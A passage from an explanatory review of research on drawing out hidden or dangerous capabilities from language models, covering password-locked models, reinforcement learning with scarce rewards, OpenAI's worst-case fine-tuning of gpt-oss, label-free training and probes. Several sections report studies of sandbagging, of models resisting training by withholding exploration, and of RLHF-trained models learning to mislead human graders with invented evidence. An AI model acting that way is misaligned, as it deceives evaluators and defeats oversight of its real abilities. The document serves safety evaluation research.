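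The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. For college science questions, the SGR was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got much less encouraging results. They suspected that earlier studies had measured difficulty badly by relying on things like school grade or the length of a question. So they took the published results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty from which models had answered it correctly. In the formula they used, which comes from educational testing, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

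$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has a chance of about 88%. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

The gains were largest in neighboring groups and shrank with distance, sometimes until the trained model did worse than the original. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest questions helped with other easy ones, but the benefit quickly faded in the harder half. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also reports that a model trained to write math solutions lost performance when moving from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy. Kordi and colleagues note that graders in that work carried over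 better, which matters when a grader can be used instead of demonstrations.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. School grade and most other human measures of difficulty were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so the "hard" questions in the earlier study probably included many that are easy for a language model. The studies also measure different things. Hase and colleagues report the share of the possible gain that easy data delivers, which can be large even when the gain is small. Kordi and colleagues report the gain itself, and because they never train and test on the same group, they have no equivalent ceiling to compare it with. Their models had also already been trained to follow instructions, which may have left less for a few examples to bring out.

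Their point about difficulty is still a serious one for an evaluator. A biologist can rank tasks by how hard they are for a biologist, but that ranking is little help in judging how far a safe task is from a dangerous one for the model. Estimating that distance by their method would require graded answers to the dangerous task.

### From artificial locks to real models

Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than many models that hide an ability for other reasons. In the main experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues added the lock by fine-tuning a finished model, and such changes can be shallow. They saw a sign of this when they trained locked models on the weak model's answers, which can't have taught them how to do the tasks well. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so the extra training had apparently disturbed the lock. The effect was much smaller than that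 of good demonstrations.

To see whether a deeper lock would hold, the researchers trained small networks from scratch with the lock in place from the start. The networks' task was to apply a series of simple functions to rows of four numbers. They needed two to four times as many demonstrations as networks locked later, though the total was still small. Nobody knows whether the same ratio would hold for a large language model, because the researchers couldn't afford to train one from scratch.

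The locked models had mostly learned to imitate a strong model specially trained for the task, so they were still well practiced at giving good answers. Abilities that a model has picked up incidentally from its training text may take more demonstrations to bring out. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary failures of elicitation.

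Deliberate sandbagging may be harder to train away than password-locking, because a password-locked model follows a fixed rule and has no goal that training could threaten. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with goals of its own might perform well whenever it detects that it is in training and still underperform elsewhere. Training on a demonstration would then change very little, because the model would already be answering that task well.

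## Can a reward replace demonstrations?

An evaluator without demonstrations may still be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which is enough for reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their password-locked models. It worked well when the model already got some answers right by itself, and badly when it almost never did.

### Fifty rounds of expert iteration

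The researchers started from the locked model without its password. In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, and an automatic check scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the 64 best answers, breaking ties at random, and used the resulting model for the next round.

Suppose the model gets 2% of its answers right at first. The first round then produces about 13 correct answers, and 51 wrong ones fill the rest of the 64-answer training set. The set is 20% correct, ten times the share among all the model's answers. A model that imitates this set will probably do better in the second round. Once it gets more than 10% right, the training set can consist entirely of correct answers.

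After 50 rounds, expert iteration had recovered most of the hidden performance in writing programs and in explaining the mistakes in faulty ones. So had another method, which had the model write two answers to each problem and trained it to favor the better one. Math went worse. The weak model was so bad at math that the locked model, imitating it, almost never produced a correct solution for the training to build on. The researchers also locked models to imitate a source of random text, and from that starting point reinforcement learning failed. (One of these models did rise above chance after a single round of training, perhaps because the extra training had disturbed the lock.)

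In a summary of the work, Roger and Greenblatt write that reinforcement learning fails only if the starting model is really bad. But the locked models had an advantage. Before the locking, the researchers had trained the weak model on the strong model's answers, so even its poor attempts were at the right kind of answer. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a real model with a hidden ability might produce attempts that are less useful for training.

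### How often a group of answers teaches anything

Many developers now use a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a grader gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. The training program then computes each answer's advantage, which in the simplest version is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

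Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Now suppose that each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are wrong is $(1-p)^G$, and the probability that all are right is $p^G$. The chance that the group contains both kinds, as *DRIFT* (2026) derives, is therefore

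$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

For a group of 64 answers and a success rate of 1%, the chance that every answer fails is $(0.99)^{64}$, or about 0.53, and the chance that every answer succeeds, $p^G$, is negligible, so about 47% of groups provide a training signal. At a success rate of 0.01%, only 0.64% do.

| Success rate on the problem | Useful groups, 8 answers each | Useful groups, 64 answers each |
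|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.64% |

When $p$ is very small, the chance is roughly $G \times p$, so larger groups help only in proportion to the extra answers they contain. At one success in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 10,000 answers, or 157 groups of 64, to get one group that changes the model. Expert iteration doesn't use groups, but it has the same problem. At that success rate, the 32,000 attempts in the password-locking experiment would have included about three correct answers, each mixed with 63 wrong ones in its round's training set.

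The success rate in the formula is for a single problem. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others has an average success rate of 1%, but none of its groups are mixed.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the task was beyond the model. Every answer in every group failed, and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's performance and the share of training problems on which all its answers failed. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since a worse model will fail more problems whatever the reason.

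A reward that stays at zero doesn't show why the model is failing. The model may lack the ability, it may need a prompt that nobody has tried, or it may be holding back. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a sandbagging model might never try its best answers during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to withhold exploration in this way could resist reinforcement learning, but that fine-tuning them on demonstrations quickly restored the missing ability. An evaluator who uses rewards because there are no demonstrations can't restore the ability that way.

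### Getting to the first success

If the model never succeeds, the evaluator can try to make early success more likely. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, compared ways of doing this on a simple puzzle. The model gets a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of ten points each, and must find the path from the center to a particular endpoint. Their small model (1.5 billion parameters) never found it. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods with features meant to help, such as credit for useful intermediate steps or encouragement to vary the answers. Two of these methods gave credit for steps that made success more likely, which doesn't help if no attempt succeeds.

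Making half of the training puzzles easier did work. After practicing on stars with five branches of five points, the model also learned to solve the large stars, with no change to the training algorithm.

The easier puzzles had to be of the right kind, though, because the model mastered two kinds and still failed the hard puzzles. After training on puzzles with only two branches, it often checked two branches of a large star and then stopped looking. After training on puzzles whose branches were only two points long, it had learned to look the answer up in the list but not to turn back from a dead end.

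An evaluator would probably not know in advance which easier tasks exercise the right skill, but could try several if they had a grader for the hard task. It is also unclear whether this training counts as elicitation, because a model that had never solved the large puzzle may have learned how to search during the training.

Another approach is to give the model the beginning of a correct solution and have it write the rest. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the length of this head start during training so that the model succeeds about half the time, when the difference between good and bad answers is most informative, and then gradually removes it. With the same training compute, this more than doubled a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new hard math problems compared with ordinary GRPO. But it needed correct solutions to about 6,800 training problems, and the evaluator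 doesn't have such solutions.

Mediocre demonstrations may be enough to get started. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from a model somewhat better than the weak one, then switched to expert iteration. This often reached high scores in fewer steps than expert iteration alone. Models trained only on flawed demonstrations fell short, but here the demonstrations only had to make correct answers common enough for the reward to reinforce.

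This first stage can go on too long. The researchers found that they should stop the imitation training earlier than the model's test score suggested. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, measured a similar effect in a programming model with 3 billion parameters. They trained versions of the model on worked solutions, making between one and nearly six passes through the data. Before reinforcement learning, the version trained longest had the highest success rate, 18.7% compared with 15.1% for the version trained shortest. But during reinforcement learning, the chance of at least one correct program in ten attempts peaked at only 48% for the longest-trained version, compared with 81% for the shortest-trained.

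The researchers think long imitation makes a model's answers too similar, so in more and more groups every answer fails and training stalls. A larger model that started with success rates of 35% to 41% didn't have this problem. With groups of eight answers, most groups become useless only when the success rate falls below about 8%.

### What a program can grade

These calculations assume that the evaluator can score as many answers as the model can write. That is realistic for attacks on practice computers and for formal proofs, because a program can check both without knowing a solution.

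Fewer tasks can be scored without known answers than one might think. In the password-locking experiments, the grader for programs ran them on test cases, but the graders for the other tasks used existing answers. An explanation of faulty code, for instance, counted as correct if it was close enough to a reference explanation. These experiments show that a model can learn from scores without seeing the answers, but for every task except programming, someone needed the answers to produce the scores.

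Nobody can check laboratory protocols at that rate, even if experts read them instead of trying them out. If one in 10,000 attempts is correct and an expert spends ten minutes on each, finding a correct one takes about 1,700 hours. If the task is to produce a classified design, scoring a guess also reveals whether it is right, so the scores would probably have to stay secret too.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

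OpenAI used reinforcement learning for a real dangerous-capability evaluation in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders could fine-tune the model to cause harm, so the company tried to find out how dangerous they could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero, and then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity.

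For biology, OpenAI's researchers gathered questions from public collections, including the WMDP benchmark, and from OpenAI's own, including one made with Gryphon Scientific. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published laboratory protocols, which produced graded problems without expert labor, and trained gpt-oss to find the errors. gpt-oss could search the web during training.

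Measuring the result took more human work. For one test, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used that weren't available online, then wrote questions about what would happen if a step went wrong. They submitted more than 100 procedures, of which 52 passed a quality check. Twelve other experts answered a set of the questions for comparison.

The fine-tuned model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored above the approximate level of human experts on long-form questions about biological threats, but remained below experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest.

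For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a harder, professional set for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions. Grading was very reliable because an attempt succeeded only if the model found the hidden text. Yet the score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of the larger practice networks without hints.

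Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, using successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and saw no improvement. A lack of demonstrations was therefore probably not what limited the model. They blame general weaknesses that its extensive earlier training had not removed, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too soon. The model had never refused these challenges, so training could not improve its results by removing refusals.

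OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring the model to the "High" level in either field. OpenAI uses that level for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The conclusion is better supported for tasks like those in the training data than for real attacks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and, for example, included many cryptography challenges but no previously unknown weaknesses in real software. Most of their tests were also harmless proxies. The study shows that a developer can make substantial progress without demonstrations of the dangerous task itself if it has many related questions with known answers.

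### Graders that can be fooled

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at getting high scores. If the grader sometimes accepts wrong answers, the model may learn to produce those answers. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they replaced the tests for their programming task with ratings from another language model, GPT-3.5. Training went faster at first, but the programs eventually got worse, because the ones GPT-3.5 rated most highly were not always correct.

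People can also be fooled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and a separate model trained on human judgments supplied the reward. The second was rewarded for any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the researchers had noticed that people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

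After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the passages and 14 points for the programs, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The mistakes had become more convincing. In one version of the passage task, the evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed more thorough ones.

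The models were small and the evaluators worked under a time limit, so experts with more time would probably catch more of the mistakes. But a task that nobody can demonstrate is often hard for experts to judge too, and extra time may help less with such tasks.

A grader like this can mislead an evaluator in both directions. If it also marks the final test, the model will seem more capable than it is. The model may also seem less capable than it is to anyone who checks the answers properly, because training could reward persuasion without bringing out the real skill. The first error could have affected OpenAI's biology results, since a language model with a marking scheme graded the long-form answers on which gpt-oss beat the experts. Wen and colleagues could see that approval no longer matched correctness only because they had the correct answers to the passage questions and an average of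 34 tests for each program.

The danger is greatest when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it will accept about 100 wrong answers and one correct one, so training will mostly reinforce mistakes. A program that checks formal proofs can keep its error rate low enough to avoid this, but the human evaluators in the passage experiment accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model had any training in how to persuade them.

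## Can a model supply its own labels or rewards?

When neither a person nor a program can score answers reliably, an evaluator can try using the model's own judgment. The model can label a set of examples and then train on those labels, or the evaluator can turn the model's answers into a reward, for instance by treating its most frequent answer as correct. These label-free methods can raise a model's score a lot if it already leans toward the right answers, but they tend to reinforce its mistakes if it doesn't.

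### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) applied a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to claims that are either true or false, such as the claim that a proposed solution to a math problem is correct. They used pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. The researchers supply the claims, and ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model.

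Imagine a prompt that lists twenty solutions to math problems, each marked True if the math is right and False if it is wrong, followed by a new solution without a mark. A model that can tell good math from bad will probably pick up the pattern and predict the missing mark. If someone had assigned the marks at random, there would be no pattern to pick up. Wen and colleagues call this property mutual predictability, and they measure it for every label in turn:

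$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

$D$ is the whole labeled set. Each term is the log probability the model assigns to label $y_i$ given the claim $x_i$ and all the other labeled claims. $P$ is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the labels are easier to predict.

Labeling every claim True would also make each label easy to predict. ICM therefore counts contradictions as well, using very simple rules. Two different answers to the same math problem can't both be right, for example, and response A can't be better than response B while B is better than A. If $I$ is the number of contradictions, the overall score is

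$$U = \alpha P - I,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much predictability matters compared with consistency.

This invented example has two questions, each with two contradictory claims. For the first question, the claims are that 7 × 8 is 56 and that it is 54. For the second, they are that the capital of Australia is Canberra and that it is Sydney. Let $\alpha$ be 1.

| Labeling | $P$ | $I$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
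| 56 and Canberra true, 54 and Sydney false | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| All four claims true | −0.4 | 4 | −4.4 |

Labeling everything true makes the labels more predictable, but it creates two contradictions. The formula counts each one twice, once in each direction, so the sensible labeling scores better.

The sensible labeling wouldn't win at the settings Wen and colleagues used. They started with $\alpha$ at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30. At 50, the sensible labeling in the example would score −60, and calling everything true would score −24. They found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so their algorithm also removes contradictions directly as it runs.

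Checking for consistency can't rule out the exact opposite of the right labeling, which marks 54 and Sydney as true, because that labeling contains no contradictions either. ICM relies on the model assigning the reversed labeling a lower probability, based on what it has learned about the meaning of "true".

### The search for labels

With 2,560 claims, there are $2^{2560}$ possible labelings, far too many to try. ICM looks for a good one by changing a few labels at a time:

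1. It picks about eight claims, labels them at random and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, favoring those related to claims that already have labels.
3. It gives this claim whichever label the model finds more likely after reading the existing labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent ways of labeling the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
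5. It keeps the change if $U$ has gone up. If $U$ has gone down by an amount $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. The search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 when $T$ is 10, but only a 14% chance when $T$ is 1. Early on, it can therefore move away from a bad labeling even if the next step lowers the score slightly. It can also relabel a claim, and it visits each claim two to four times on average.

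A search that starts with no labels gives the model too little information to identify the task, while one that starts with random labels on every claim tends to get stuck with a poor set of labels. Starting with eight random labels was a workable compromise. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

After the search, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it produced, or put as many of the labeled examples as possible in the prompt.

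### How well the labels worked

On two benchmarks, ICM's labels worked almost as well as correct ones. Llama models judged solutions to grade-school math problems (GSM8K) with 77.0% accuracy after training on ICM's labels and 78.1% after training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When models judged which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for labels from human annotators.

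An evaluator who can't get good answers from people should be more interested in another test. Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. People got about 60% right. The model reached 80% with ICM, the same as with correct labels, so its accuracy wasn't limited to what people could do. (The researchers could measure this because the bloggers had stated their gender.)

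Wen and colleagues tested whether models could simply tolerate some wrong labels. They introduced random mistakes into correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as ICM's, and these worked substantially less well. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are more useful because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

They then used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labeled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They fine-tuned a model on these labels to score answers, and used this reward model for reinforcement learning. They used a more advanced reward model to compare the resulting assistant with one whose reward model had learned from high-quality human labels. The two did about equally well on average, but the assistant trained without human labels was better at chat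 and safety and worse at math and programming.

Human labels may still be better for strong models when there are enough labels. With 5,000 examples, ICM slightly outperformed human labels on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku but fell behind on Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

### Much simpler methods work nearly as well

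ICM succeeded partly because the tasks were easy to elicit. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the model with no examples and the same model with many correctly labeled ones. The examples presumably helped by showing the model what kind of question it was answering and what form the answer should take.

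The researchers did better by reusing the model's predictions as examples in the next prompt and correcting contradictions between rounds. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap without searching for mutually predictable labels. An evaluator can try it quickly. Labeling 1,000 examples with a simple method took about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256 on the same kind of task.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on the chatbot responses, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Someone without the correct answers would not have known to stop the search at 75%.

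Their follow-up weakens two of the original results. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule relied on the correct labels, because it required answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label. If the model labeled one false answer correctly, the rule could correct its labels for others. On the blog posts, the untrained model scored about 75% in their version of the test, up from 65% in the original, which left only a few points to gain. They aren't sure why the scores differ, but the original prompts ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the starting scores. In the text Llama models process, a space like that usually comes before a number, not a word.

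Correct labels also had a clear advantage in larger training runs. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by around ten points, while the simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to near chance. The researchers think large runs with correct labels teach the model something new. If so, the label-free methods' failure to keep up doesn't mean they missed a hidden capability.

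### When the model settles on a different idea

Wen and colleagues designed one task so that ICM would fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned it. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

Nothing in the instructions or the poems pointed to the preference for the word "sun", and a language model has learned many other criteria for a good poem. The model could surely have found the word if the instructions had mentioned it. Wen and colleagues say that the concept was not salient, meaning that the model did not already represent it strongly enough for a label-free method to settle on it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically, showing that this kind of training succeeds when the model's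 existing predictions are close to the process that produced the data.

An evaluator can describe a dangerous task much more precisely than "choose the better poem", but several concepts may still fit the description. A model asked whether a technical plan would work could instead judge whether the plan sounds like something an expert would write. Both concepts may produce consistent, predictable labels, and they will agree on most easy examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks make label-free methods look better than they are, partly because those benchmarks are unlike many real datasets.

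A few correct labels may be enough to guide the search toward accurate ones. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes using ICM to predict how people in different countries answer opinion surveys. For Nigeria, one of the three countries where it had been least accurate, four human labels raised accuracy by more than thirty points. But the coherence score fell, so an evaluator who compared the two sets of labels by score alone would have kept the less accurate one.

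### Rewarding the most common answer

Reinforcement learning can also work without outside answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the training program takes the most common one as its estimate of the correct answer. It gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches this estimate and 0 to the others.

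The gains in math were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in math, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. On another competition, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above what a majority vote among its original answers would have scored, so the training did more than teach it to reproduce that vote.

The method improved scores much less in science. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while the other five models in the main comparison gained between one and five points. For an evaluator interested in biology or chemistry, these results are probably more relevant than the math results.

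The method works on AIME even though the majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. Suppose the true answer to a problem is 15 and the model writes ten answers: three are 12, one is 15, and the other six are all different and all wrong. The vote picks 12, but the six scattered answers rightly get a reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

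This explains why a wrong vote does limited damage, but not why the model improves. In the example, training makes the wrong answer, 12, more likely and the correct answer, 15, less likely. The improvement has to come from problems on which the vote is right, or from habits that help on all problems. There are some signs of such habits. On the easiest problems in another math benchmark, a small model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average answer shrank from about 2,300 tokens (short pieces of text) to about 600. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so some of the original answers may have been cut off before reaching a conclusion.

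### Why self-made rewards sharpen what is already there

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a model. Their analysis includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the current version of the model. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the ideal result of one round of training is

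$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}.$$

All the other answers become less likely by the same factor. The table applies this formula, with $\beta = 1$, to an invented problem where the most common answer is wrong.

| Round | Most common answer (wrong) | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
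| 3 | 93% | 3% | 3% |

Real training covers only part of this distance in each round, but moves in the same direction. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 100% if training keeps raising it and the same answer keeps winning the vote. This is called sharpening, because the model puts more and more probability on the answer it was already most likely to give.

Sharpening can make a capability harder to find. In the example, ten attempts had a 97% chance of including the correct answer at the start, but only about a 30% chance after three rounds. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) notes that correct answers can disappear from a model's attempts early in this kind of training, after which even a reliable way to check the attempts doesn't help. An evaluator should therefore keep the original model and test it too.

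Other methods reward the model's confidence directly, without a vote. One uses the probability that the model gives to its whole answer. Another favors answers in which the model was fairly sure of each token. He and colleagues show that these rewards also sharpen the model's initial preferences. But the probability of a whole answer is a product of many numbers below 1, so the model can raise it by writing less, and in the experiments its answers became too short. Rewarding average confidence across tokens led to repetitive text, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

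In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 math problems with majority-vote rewards. At first it matched or beat a model trained with correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They adjusted the settings of five such methods, and nearly all of them eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model, where the self-assessed reward reached 0.999 as accuracy dropped from 80% to 50%.

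He and colleagues showed the sharpening more directly by training the model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Majority-vote training collapsed on 512 or more problems but not on 32 or 128. The model even got better at other math problems after training on 32 problems for which almost all the votes were wrong. The researchers think training on so few problems changes the model only locally. This helps evaluators, who will often have only a few dozen dangerous tasks.

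He et al. also propose using when a model collapses as a test. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The test could help an evaluator identify which models have abilities worth drawing out, and they say it doesn't require correct answers. But they define collapse as the point at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and reward accuracy measures whether the rewards match those based on correct answers. An evaluator without correct answers would need some other sign of collapse.

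### Rewards with no information in them

If training mostly sharpens what a model already does, the reward may not need to be informative. Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this by assigning rewards at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that in this test Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

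It isn't clear why this works. Reinforcement learning programs usually limit how much one update can change the model, and Shao and colleagues suspect this limit favors text the model was already likely to produce. Another possible explanation is that the Qwen model was trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated calculations, which the model can't have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

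Memorization can't be the whole explanation, however, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too. Mao, Yu and colleagues studied copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in training. The early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Copies from a subsequent stage, which used more specialized training data, could improve a lot with either.

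Mao and colleagues suggest using random rewards to look for dormant abilities. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a model that improves on new problems after training on them probably had most of the ability already. This is harder to conclude after fine-tuning on demonstrations, because the model may have learned the ability from them.

But the results vary enormously from run to run. In one experiment, a copy of the model that started at 13.5% finished at 80% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. An evaluator would need problems with known answers to find the best run.

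### From math problems to dangerous tasks

Label-free methods still need questions to work on. Wen and colleagues used more than 2,000 examples for each of their main benchmarks. Mao and colleagues did find that one copy of OLMo-2 could improve when the questions were random strings of tokens, as long as the instruction to solve a math problem remained. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while no run without the instruction got above 23%. But that copy was already good enough at math to benefit from random rewards, and nobody would know whether a model had reached the same stage on a dangerous task.

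ICM also needs proposed answers for the model to judge. The model can write these itself, as language models did for the math problems. For a weapons question, this would produce a large collection of attempted solutions, labeled by whether the model considers them correct. If the method worked, the collection would be as dangerous as the demonstrations the evaluator could not or would not compile.

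*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the online post that announced ICM, says that the method doesn't work with long inputs because it has to fit many examples into one prompt. For Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues used a variant that replaces the prompt with fine-tuning. They trained the model on most of the labeled data, used it to relabel the rest, and repeated this until every part had been relabeled. This allows long examples but takes many training runs.

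The main experiments with ICM tested whether a model could judge answers, but most dangerous capabilities involve producing them. A model may recognize a working program without being able to write one. An evaluator could extend the method to producing answers by training a reward model on the model's labels and using it as the grader in reinforcement learning, as Wen and colleagues did with Claude.

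But a grader that makes mistakes is little help when correct answers are rare. A grader as accurate as the model that judged math solutions (77%) could accept nearly a quarter of all wrong answers, and training would then mostly reinforce mistakes.

Majority voting avoids a separate grader, but it requires answers that a program can compare. A program can easily count how many solutions give 15 as the final answer, but two working attacks on a computer network may have almost nothing in common, and two good research plans will rarely match word for word. Voting therefore suits multiple-choice proxy tests better than the tasks they stand in for.

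Sandbagging would also be a problem for majority voting. If a model gives mostly poor answers to dangerous questions, the most common answer will often be a poor one, and rewarding it would strengthen the sandbagging that the evaluator is trying to remove.

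## Can reading a model's activations reveal a capability it does not show?

Even when a model's answers are mostly bad, its activations may contain information that the answers leave out. An evaluator could train probes on a model that does poorly at a dangerous task and look for signs that it could do better. Different probes look for different signs:

- An *answer probe* predicts whether a proposed answer is correct. Training one normally takes examples with known answers, though a label-free method may be able to do without them.
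- A *concept probe* predicts whether some concept that matters for the task is present, such as a threat to a particular chess piece. Someone has to label examples of each concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers can only find concepts this way if they were already looking for them.
- A *deception probe* predicts whether the model is being dishonest, which may include holding back on a test. Its training examples can be ordinary true and false statements.

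Only a deception probe can be built without any data from the dangerous domain, but the evaluator still needs some dangerous questions to run it on.

### Looking for the truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known label-free way to train an answer probe, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). (Burns also led the later study of weak teachers and strong students.)

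CCS starts with yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" It writes out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations for both versions. Exactly one version is true, so a probe that detects truth should give the two versions opposite scores. But the versions also end in different words, and a probe could detect those instead. CCS therefore subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions.

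The probe takes a weighted sum of the remaining activations and converts it into a score $p$ between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true. With $x^+$ for the "Yes" version and $x^-$ for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

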